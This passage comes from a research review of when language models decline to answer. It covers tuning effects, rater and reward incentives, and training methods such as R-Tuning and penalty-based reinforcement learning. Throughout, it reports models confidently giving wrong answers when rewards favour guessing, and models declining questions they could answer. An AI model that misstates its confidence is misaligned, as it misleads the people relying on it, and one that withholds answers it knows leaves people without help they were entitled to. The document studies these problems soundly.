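$$P = \alpha + \frac{1 - \alpha}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = 2P - 1$$

By the same formula, an accuracy of 66.1% on the declined questions means the models knew about 32% of the answers, compared with 59% for all the questions. On that estimate, the models withheld many answers they knew, but they were less likely to know the answer to a question they declined than to a question in general.

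The researchers argue that the extra option itself triggers much of the abstention, because the models chose unrelated words such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean" at rates within 6.2 points of the rate for the original wording. One model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". But the instruction above the options still asked whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined, and the unrelated word was the only option left for "undetermined". The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of the extra option from that of the instruction.

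In a logic problem, "Unknown" can also mean that the facts don't settle the answer, rather than that the model couldn't work it out. When asked why they had chosen it, the models answered that the problem was unanswerable, rather than too difficult, in 94.6% to 100% of cases. In one problem, Jack is either a human or a phone, and the other facts imply that he is human, so the conclusion that Jack is an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano missed that implication, reasoned that Jack didn't have to be an iPhone, and wrongly chose "Uncertain". The three models chose this option on 85.1% of the problems that the facts did leave unsettled and on 34.5% of the others.

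Ordinary multiple-choice questions come closer to testing for ignorance. When "Unknown" was added as an option to science, medical and general-knowledge questions with four lettered answers, the models chose it at most 2.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano got about 24% of the general-knowledge questions wrong without the option but declined only 2.4% with it. Even if it would have got every declined question wrong, it avoided only about a tenth of its errors by declining.

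These results may not apply to the public versions of the three models. According to a note in the paper, the company that provided access ran the models on its own hardware, and they performed very differently from the public versions.

### The same option before and after tuning

To see where this behaviour comes from, Ling and colleagues gave the logic problems to base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 models at four sizes. At the two smaller sizes, E2B and E4B, the tuned models were more accurate but chose "Unknown" more often on problems that had an answer. On FLD, abstention rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained.

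At the two larger sizes, 26B and 31B, the base models chose "Unknown" about as often as their tuned versions. The tuned models chose it less often as they got bigger, while the base models chose it more often. Ling and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning induces the behaviour and that size reduces it. That describes the tuned models well, but the large base models acquired the tendency without instruction tuning.

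The paper reports only how often each version abstained and how accurate it was, so it doesn't show whether the base models declined the questions they would have got wrong. The researchers reran declined questions without the option to abstain only for the three commercial models. But they gave every Gemma model both the three-option prompt and the two-option prompt, which forces an answer. They could therefore match the two runs question by question and produce the scoring table that is missing for base models.

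Ling and colleagues also examined the layers of three versions of OLMo 3 7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and one trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They used a logit lens, which applies the network's last step to each earlier layer to see which token it would predict from that layer. They measured the ratio of the probability of "UNKNOWN" to the combined probability of "PROVED" and "DISPROVED", and how much this ratio rose when the prompt listed "UNKNOWN" as an option.

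The rise came mainly in the last eight of the 33 layers. At the final layer, the ratio rose by a factor of about 120,000 in the fine-tuned model, 220 in the base model and 1.8 in the reinforcement learning model (increases of 11.7, 5.4 and 0.6 in its natural logarithm). The researchers take this as evidence that supervised fine-tuning is mainly responsible.

Some increase is expected in the base model even if it has no tendency to abstain, because any language model becomes more likely to produce a word that the prompt has just offered as an answer. For the fine-tuned model, a huge increase might still leave "UNKNOWN" an unlikely answer if its probability was extremely low before the prompt listed it. The prompts also differed in format, with plain text for the base model and a chat format for the other two. The analysis supports a link between fine-tuning and sensitivity to the option, but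 it provides little evidence about which questions each version would decline.

### Demonstrations, raters and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies. The people or models that write these examples generally don't know what the model in training knows, so the examples can teach it to withhold answers it knows or to state things it doesn't know.

Ling and colleagues add that an example with an unanswerable question looks the same as one with a question that was merely too hard, because both end in an abstention. The model may therefore learn that "Unknown" is acceptable whenever a problem is difficult. This would explain why tuning made the smaller Gemma models both more accurate and more prone to abstain.

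Fine-tuning can also make models abstain less often, whether or not a question has an answer. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models on questions about when things happened, including some that had no answer. Supervised fine-tuning was meant to teach the models to abstain. Afterwards they abstained less on the answerable questions, which was an improvement, but they also abstained less on the unanswerable ones. Reinforcement learning improved abstention on the easier set of questions, but on the harder set the models avoided abstaining and answered many more of the unanswerable questions.

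There is little direct evidence about how the fine-tuning examples themselves affect abstention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which traces abstentions back to individual fine-tuning examples, describes the effect of realistic training data on abstention as underexplored.

Preference optimisation depends on what raters can check. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of being right, raters always prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", and they prefer a wrong answer with probability $d$ because they don't notice the error. The answer then beats "I don't know" with probability

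$$p + (1 - p)\,d$$

If raters miss half of the errors, they prefer an answer to "I don't know" at least half the time, however small the model's chance $p$ of being right, so answering never loses on average. If they miss only 20%, "I don't know" wins on average whenever $p$ is below 37.5%. If raters also like confident replies, $d$, the chance that they prefer a wrong answer to "I don't know", is even higher.

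Preference optimisation raised abstention recall in *AbstentionBench*, which seems to conflict with this. But most of the benchmark's questions have a fault that a careful rater can see, such as a false assumption. With an ordinary factual question, a rater can't tell whether the model knows the answer, and may not know it themselves. Preference training could therefore teach a model to object to faulty questions but guess on sound ones. Ling and colleagues suggest a different effect, in which raters treat any abstention as the safe choice and reward it even when the model could have answered.

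Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards treats "I don't know" as a failure, so it favours guessing, as explained earlier. The pressure isn't equal on all questions, though. Suppose a model answers a question with probability $a$ and, when it answers, is right with probability $p$. Its expected reward is $ap$. If $z$ is the log-odds of answering, then

$$\frac{d(ap)}{dz} = a(1-a)\,p$$

If a model starts out equally likely to answer two questions, training pushes it towards answering nine times as strongly on one it would get right 90% of the time as on one it would get right 10% of the time. There is no push on a question it never gets right. In principle, this training could make the model abstain less often while concentrating its remaining abstentions on questions it would get wrong. It would lose that benefit if it learned a general habit of answering instead. We can't tell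 which outcome occurred from the small drop in Tülu's recall, because that recall was measured on unanswerable questions.

Post-training may also destroy the information a model would need to decline well. It does make token probabilities less calibrated, and Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common. They also sampled several answers to the same question and measured how much their meanings varied. This measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones.

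The same study's token probabilities look much more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B gave a probability of at least 0.95 to 25% of its answers, and 89% of those were right, compared with 31% of the rest. The base model gave such a high probability to only 6% of its answers, of which 97% were right, compared with 52% of the rest. An assistant that declined whenever its answer's probability was below 0.95 would therefore still withhold many more wrong answers than right ones. So a loss of information in post-training can't fully explain why assistants answer so many questions they get wrong.

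### Current assistants

Published comparisons of assistants mostly show how often they answer and how often they are wrong. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that early models often avoided users' questions, while larger models with more post-training much more often gave plausible but wrong answers. Avoidance may have declined partly because later models follow instructions better, since an early model could avoid a question simply by failing to respond to it.

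Recent figures vary widely between models and tests. GPT-6 Astra declined nearly all of the financial questions described earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was more inclined to answer on AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test from the company Artificial Analysis. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, it had the highest accuracy of the models tested but ranked only 15th on the "non-hallucination rate", which measures how often a model declines instead of giving a wrong answer.

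A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose one model gets 60 questions right and 30 wrong and declines 10, while another gets 30 right and 20 wrong and declines 50. Of the questions it doesn't get right, the first declines 25% and the second 71%. The second looks much more honest on that measure, but it may have declined many questions it could have answered, and a model that declined everything would get a perfect score.

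Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, when answering factual questions from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. If the net score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, roughly half of the additional answers were right. Mythos 5.1 would then have answered more questions without becoming clearly better or worse at choosing which to answer.

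In July 2026, Anthropic reported a more direct mismatch between confidence and wording in another model, Claude Opus 5. In what it called a surprising number of cases, the model confidently stated an answer despite having some sign that it might be wrong.

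## Training models to decline the questions they would get wrong

Developers can also find the questions that a particular model gets wrong and train it to decline them. In several studies, this training made models much better at declining questions they would get wrong. It is less clear whether the trained models use information they already had from pretraining or have only learned what hard questions look like.

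### "I don't know" on the model's own failures

The basic method uses a set of questions with known answers. The developer samples one or more answers to each question from the model, checks whether they are correct, and fine-tunes the model to answer the questions it got right and say "I don't know" to the ones it got wrong.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, did this with the base models LLaMA (7 and 13 billion parameters) and OpenLLaMA (3 billion). Each model first answered every training question once. In the main version of the method, the model still gives an answer and then adds whether it is sure. The training text contains the question, the correct answer and a query about whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it had got it wrong. In another version, an expression of uncertainty replaces the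 answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses R-Tuning to train the model to reply "I don't know" in place of the answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured each tuned model's accuracy on the questions it answered. The original base models also had high accuracy on those questions, so the tuned models seem to have answered mostly questions the base models could answer. But a model can do well on both measures by declining every question that isn't easy, and neither measure shows how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly.

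Their other measure, average precision, partly accounts for this. It ranks answers by confidence and averages the accuracy above each cut-off. However, the score depends on overall accuracy as well as ranking, so a model that is right 90% of the time scores about 90% even if its ranking is random. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, R-Tuning and ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers both scored about 93% to 94% on topics from the training data. On new topics, R-Tuning scored 13 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning for LLaMA 13B but 3.5 points lower for LLaMA 7B.

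The tuned models also refused 87% to 99% of questions that had a false assumption or no definite answer. The base models refused only 2% to 28%, even though the prompt included permission to refuse.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, measured excess caution directly by comparing a model's replies before and after training. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of previously correct answers that the model now withholds:

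$$\text{over-conservativeness} = \frac{\text{right before, declined after}}{\text{right before}}$$

Their prudence score is the share of questions the model now declines, out of those it didn't get right either before or after training.

They fine-tuned LLaMA2-Chat 13B, a post-trained model, on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, with ten sampled answers to each. They trained one version, Absolute, to say "I don't know" only to questions where all ten answers were wrong. For another, Multisample, they used every sample as a training example but replaced the wrong answers with "I don't know", so a question with seven correct answers contributed those seven and three examples of "I don't know". The table compares both versions with the original model given a prompt that allowed it to decline.

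| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Compared with the prompt, training with Absolute made the model decline more of the questions it couldn't answer and fewer of those it could, so the model chose better which questions to decline rather than just declining more often. Training with Multisample prevented many more errors but withheld more correct answers.

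We can estimate from the totals how closely Multisample's "I don't know" responses tracked errors. The original model got 26% of all the questions wrong, but between 50% and 60% of the ones the trained model declined. We can't narrow that range because the published scores don't show how many of the original model's errors training corrected. The comparison also uses the original model's answers, so it doesn't measure how often the trained model would have been wrong if forced to answer.

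Yang and colleagues then tested the models on two new sets of questions, one about scientific papers published in 2023, which the models couldn't have known about, and one they could very probably answer. The Multisample model declined 86% of the first set and 9% of the second. This is good evidence that the behaviour extends beyond TriviaQA, although questions about recent papers may be easy to recognise by their style.

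They also trained a version on the correct answers to all 8,000 questions, including about a quarter whose answers the model probably didn't know. Its accuracy on the questions it could previously answer fell from 100% to 88%. Teaching a model to state facts it doesn't know may therefore make it worse at using the facts it already has.

However, training a model to abstain doesn't always make it better at choosing which questions to decline, as Trust-Align 3B showed earlier. *DeclineCraft* also tested a larger Trust-Align model. Training raised the share of correct abstentions from 36% to 89% for the smaller model and from 57% to 90% for the larger one, but both then attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions, while every other setup in the benchmark attempted at least 79%. The test is a little unfair to these models because it also accepts answers from memory, and they learned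 to abstain whenever the retrieved documents lacked the answer. Still, *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes both excessive abstention and continued hallucination as known problems with this kind of fine-tuning.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Fine-tuning on failures requires the developer to decide in advance how unreliable an answer must be before "I don't know" replaces it. Reinforcement learning can build that decision into the reward, with the kind of penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, a model with a probability $p$ of being correct should answer only when its expected reward is above zero:

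$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct. With $\lambda = 3$, the threshold is 75%. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average when $\lambda = 1$, so the model should give it. When $\lambda = 3$, the same answer is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should withhold it.

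The derivation assumes a test-taker who knows $p$, but a model in training only receives rewards for its attempts. The penalty changes the push towards answering from $a(1-a)\,p$, the earlier result for right-or-wrong rewards, to

$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[p - \lambda(1-p)\bigr]$$

Here $a$ is again the probability that the model answers. Below the threshold the push is negative, so training favours declining. At $\lambda = 1$, training pushes the model towards answering a question it gets right 90% of the time, and equally hard towards declining one it gets right 10% of the time, if $a$ starts out the same for both. To benefit from this training, the model needs a cue that predicts whether it will be right. The cue could be an internal sign that it lacks the fact, or just the length of the question.

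Reinforcement learning also adjusts to changes in the model, because the rewards are based on its current attempts. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) instead labels questions as known or unknown based on what the initial model got right, and these labels can become outdated as training changes what the model can answer.

### Reinforced Hesitation

*Honesty over Accuracy* calls penalty training Reinforced Hesitation. The researchers first tried stating the penalty in the prompt. They tested eleven leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school maths, medical and graduate-level science questions, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

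They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small post-trained model, on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each puzzle had five to seven people, and the model had to work out who was a knight and who was a knave. They trained a separate version of the model for each penalty.

Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it got less than 2% wrong, and declined 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones. At a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easier puzzles for a while, then went back to answering most of them. At 20, it learned to decline everything.

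The results were less clear-cut on maths problems. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of the MATH dataset and tested each version 16 times on 2,538 problems. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 6.25%, while correct answers fell by only about one point, to 87.6%. With a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained 34% of the time.

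The researchers then had the unpenalised version answer the declined problems. They counted a problem as declined if the model abstained in at least half of its 16 attempts. Overall, the unpenalised version got 88.5% of its answers right.

| Penalty | Threshold for answering | Problems declined | Unpenalised version's accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 154 | 33.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 200 | 41.4% |
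| 5 | 83% | 321 | 54.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 878 | 75.2% |

The version with a penalty of 1 declined only 6% of the problems, but these accounted for about a third of the unpenalised version's wrong answers. On the rest, the unpenalised version was right about 92% of the time. In every row, the unpenalised version's accuracy on the declined problems is below the threshold, so declining them was, on average, the right choice under that row's penalty. This is strong evidence of tracking, even though the answers came from a related model.

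In a second experiment, the researchers took the puzzle-solving version with a penalty of 1 and asked it again, up to 64 times, whenever it abstained. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. The model therefore eventually solved about four fifths of the puzzles it had first declined, compared with about 96% of those it answered straight away. The retries counted only answers the model chose to give, so they probably overstate how often it would have been right if forced to answer. Even so, many of its abstentions reflected an unsuccessful attempt at a puzzle it was able to solve.

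The researchers read 44 of the model's abstentions, and 59% included reasons such as lack of time or an attempt that was taking too long. A long, tangled solution is a useful warning sign, which a base model doesn't have when it must say "I don't know" immediately after a factual question.

Medical questions are closer to a test of factual knowledge. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a multiple-choice set, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. With a penalty of 1, the model declined 2,020 of 4,183 questions. The unpenalised version got 37.6% of those right, compared with 50.1% of all the questions and about 62% of the rest. Random guessing would get 25%, so some of its correct answers to the declined questions were probably lucky. The result carried over to MedQA, whose questions are about ten times as long. The unpenalised version got 36.0% of the declined questions right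 there, compared with 52.5% overall. With a penalty of 10, the model declined over 99% of both sets. This is reasonable because no version reached the 91% accuracy that this penalty requires, even on the questions it answered.

Training a single model to handle every penalty worked less well. The researchers stated a randomly chosen penalty in each maths prompt during training. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest stated penalty to the highest, compared with a 34-point difference between the separately trained versions.

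### Abstain-R1 and unanswerable questions

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) also used reinforcement learning to teach a model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to say "I don't know", but for unanswerable questions, such as a maths problem with an undefined variable. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned a reward of 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model also explained correctly what was missing. On an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1.

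The rewards for answerable questions reverse the penalty rule. A model that recognises a question as answerable should always guess, even if it has no chance of being right. More generally, let $u$ be the probability that the question is unanswerable, and $p$ the probability that the model would get it right if it were answerable. Assuming that the model can explain what is missing, "I don't know" has the higher expected reward when

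$$u - (1-u) > (1-u)\,p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad u > \frac{1+p}{2+p}$$

The threshold for $u$ is 1/2 if the model is certain to be wrong and 2/3 if it is certain to be right. The best strategy therefore depends mainly on whether the question looks faulty, and only a little on how likely the model is to be right.

After training, the model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions on the researchers' own test, up from 9.4%, and its accuracy on answerable ones rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. It declined 20.4% of answerable questions, up from 18.8%. When trained without the penalty for declining answerable questions, it declined 36.2% of them. Liang and colleagues didn't force the model to answer the questions it declined, so the results don't show whether it would have got those questions wrong.

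### Thresholds that the model had not seen

Moon tested whether training could make a model follow a threshold stated in the prompt, which the open models in the same study had failed to do. The experiment used OLMo 3 7B Instruct and 2,276 questions from TriviaQA. The model learned to answer only if its P(True), again rescaled to match accuracy, was above the stated threshold, and to reply "I don't know" otherwise. Some training prompts stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. Others stated no rule or told the model never to abstain, and these were always followed by an answer.

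The trained model answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9. At thresholds it hadn't seen, it answered 17% at 0.3, 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75. It should have answered more questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, because a lower threshold is more lenient. At 0.75, it did no better than always abstaining, and it withheld about 95% of the correct answers whose rescaled P(True) was above the threshold.

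The choice of training thresholds may explain part of this. At 0.9, the model was trained to answer only 3.3% of the questions, so in effect it learned one useful threshold and one instruction to always abstain. Moon later trained a version on four thresholds, and it answered fewer questions each time the threshold rose substantially: 64% at 0.3, 54% at 0.4, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It also scored better than always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds that were not used in training. But it failed Moon's planned test, which required its choices at each new threshold to match the P(True) rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighbouring one. Moon trained this version only once and with 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

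The learned abstention was also easy to remove. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the first trained model went from answering 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 to answering between 93% and 94%. The four-threshold version also answered 93% with this line. The line raised the original model's share from 38% to 97%, so training had not made abstention robust to an instruction that already suppressed it.

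Applying the P(True) rule to the original model's forced answers worked better than training the model to decline. With 1 point for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, the rule scored 3.6 points per 100 questions at a threshold of 0.75. The trained model scored 0.4 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Part of the difference may be that P(True) is calculated from a finished answer, while the trained model has to decide whether to answer before it gives one.

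Moon then tested what the model had learned about its own errors. One control version was trained on the same prompts, with the same number of answers at each threshold, but another model's confidence determined which questions to answer. Moon found no advantage at equal coverage for the version trained on OLMo 3's own confidence. A policy that declined the questions other models tended to get wrong also chose about as well as the trained model. The trained model chose better than a policy that used only surface features, such as a question's topic type and the popularity of its subject. Moon therefore describes what the model learned as a sense of general difficulty rather than self-knowledge.

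Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better. After the same training on two thresholds, it earned 8.8 points per 100 questions at the unseen threshold of 0.75, while the original model lost 5.4. Training on its own confidence also led to slightly better choices than training on the other model's, by more than chance would easily explain. This was a single training run with 500 test questions, but it shows that not every model fails as OLMo 3 did. The training targets may have helped, since at the 0.9 threshold they had Qwen answer 29% of its questions.

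### Existing self-knowledge or a new classifier

A model that learns to decline the questions it would get wrong may have already been able to detect them and only learned to say so, or it may have learned from the training labels which kinds of questions models generally get wrong. Both would improve its score on new questions, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the base model could already detect the questions it would get wrong.

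Labels based on a model's own failures contain a lot of information about how hard the questions are for models in general. Zhang and colleagues sampled GPT-3.5's answers to the questions they had used for R-Tuning. On most of the datasets, these answers varied more for questions the LLaMA models had got wrong than for those they had got right. A LLaMA model could therefore learn to say "I am unsure" to many of the questions it would get wrong by recognizing features that also make them hard for GPT-3.5.

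One way to keep outside information out of the labels is to take them from the model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the same base models. They sampled ten answers to each question and attached "I am unsure" to the half of the questions whose answers varied most. Training on these labels gave higher average precision than training on labels from right and wrong answers in all six comparisons on ParaRel, but in only two of six on MMLU. The training text still included the correct answers, but they were not used to decide which questions to mark as unsure.

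*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) went further and removed correct answers from the training data. It kept the model's own answer where the model's confidence was high and substituted "I'm not sure" where it was low. These labels worked about as well as labels based on correctness. Both studies suggest that a model's existing uncertainty provides most of the information this training needs, and that fine-tuning can teach the model to express that uncertainty in words. But a model is usually less confident on questions that are hard for every model, so this method alone can't distinguish self-knowledge from a sense of which questions are generally hard.

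Researchers can test whether a model trained on its own failures has learned anything about itself by comparing it with a version trained on another model's failures, provided they look at the questions where the two models differ. Suppose models A and B each get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 300 of those errors are on the same questions. If A learns to decline exactly the questions that B gets wrong, it will get 75% of the declined questions wrong when forced to answer, compared with 17% of the rest. Its admissions track its errors closely, even though the labels weren't specific to A. But on the 200 questions where the models differ, A declines the 100 it would get right and answers the 100 it would get wrong. A version trained on its own failures should do much better on those 200 questions if it has learned anything about itself.

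Even that wouldn't prove that the knowledge was there before training. If A is unusually weak on Norwegian football, its labels could teach it to decline questions on that topic without it having any sense of what it remembers. A researcher can check this by training B on A's labels too. Kadavath and colleagues did this with P(IK), training each of two models on the other's labels as well as its own. Only one of the models predicted its own success better than the other model predicted it.

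*Strangers to Themselves* studied whether fine-tuning can give models self-knowledge, using training targets that contained only the difference between a model's behaviour and that of a typical language model. A researcher could adapt this approach to abstention by training a model on questions that it gets right and most other models get wrong, or the reverse, so that a question's general difficulty would not help the model decide whether to abstain.

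The most direct test for a base model would be to fine-tune it to say "I don't know" to a random selection of questions and to answer the others. Because these labels contain no information about errors, they would teach the model the reply and roughly how often to use it, but not which questions to use it on. If the model then said "I don't know" more often to new questions that it got wrong when forced to answer, it could not have learned that pattern from the labels. The pattern could still come from how hard the questions are for models in general, so a researcher would also need to check questions that some models get right and others get wrong.
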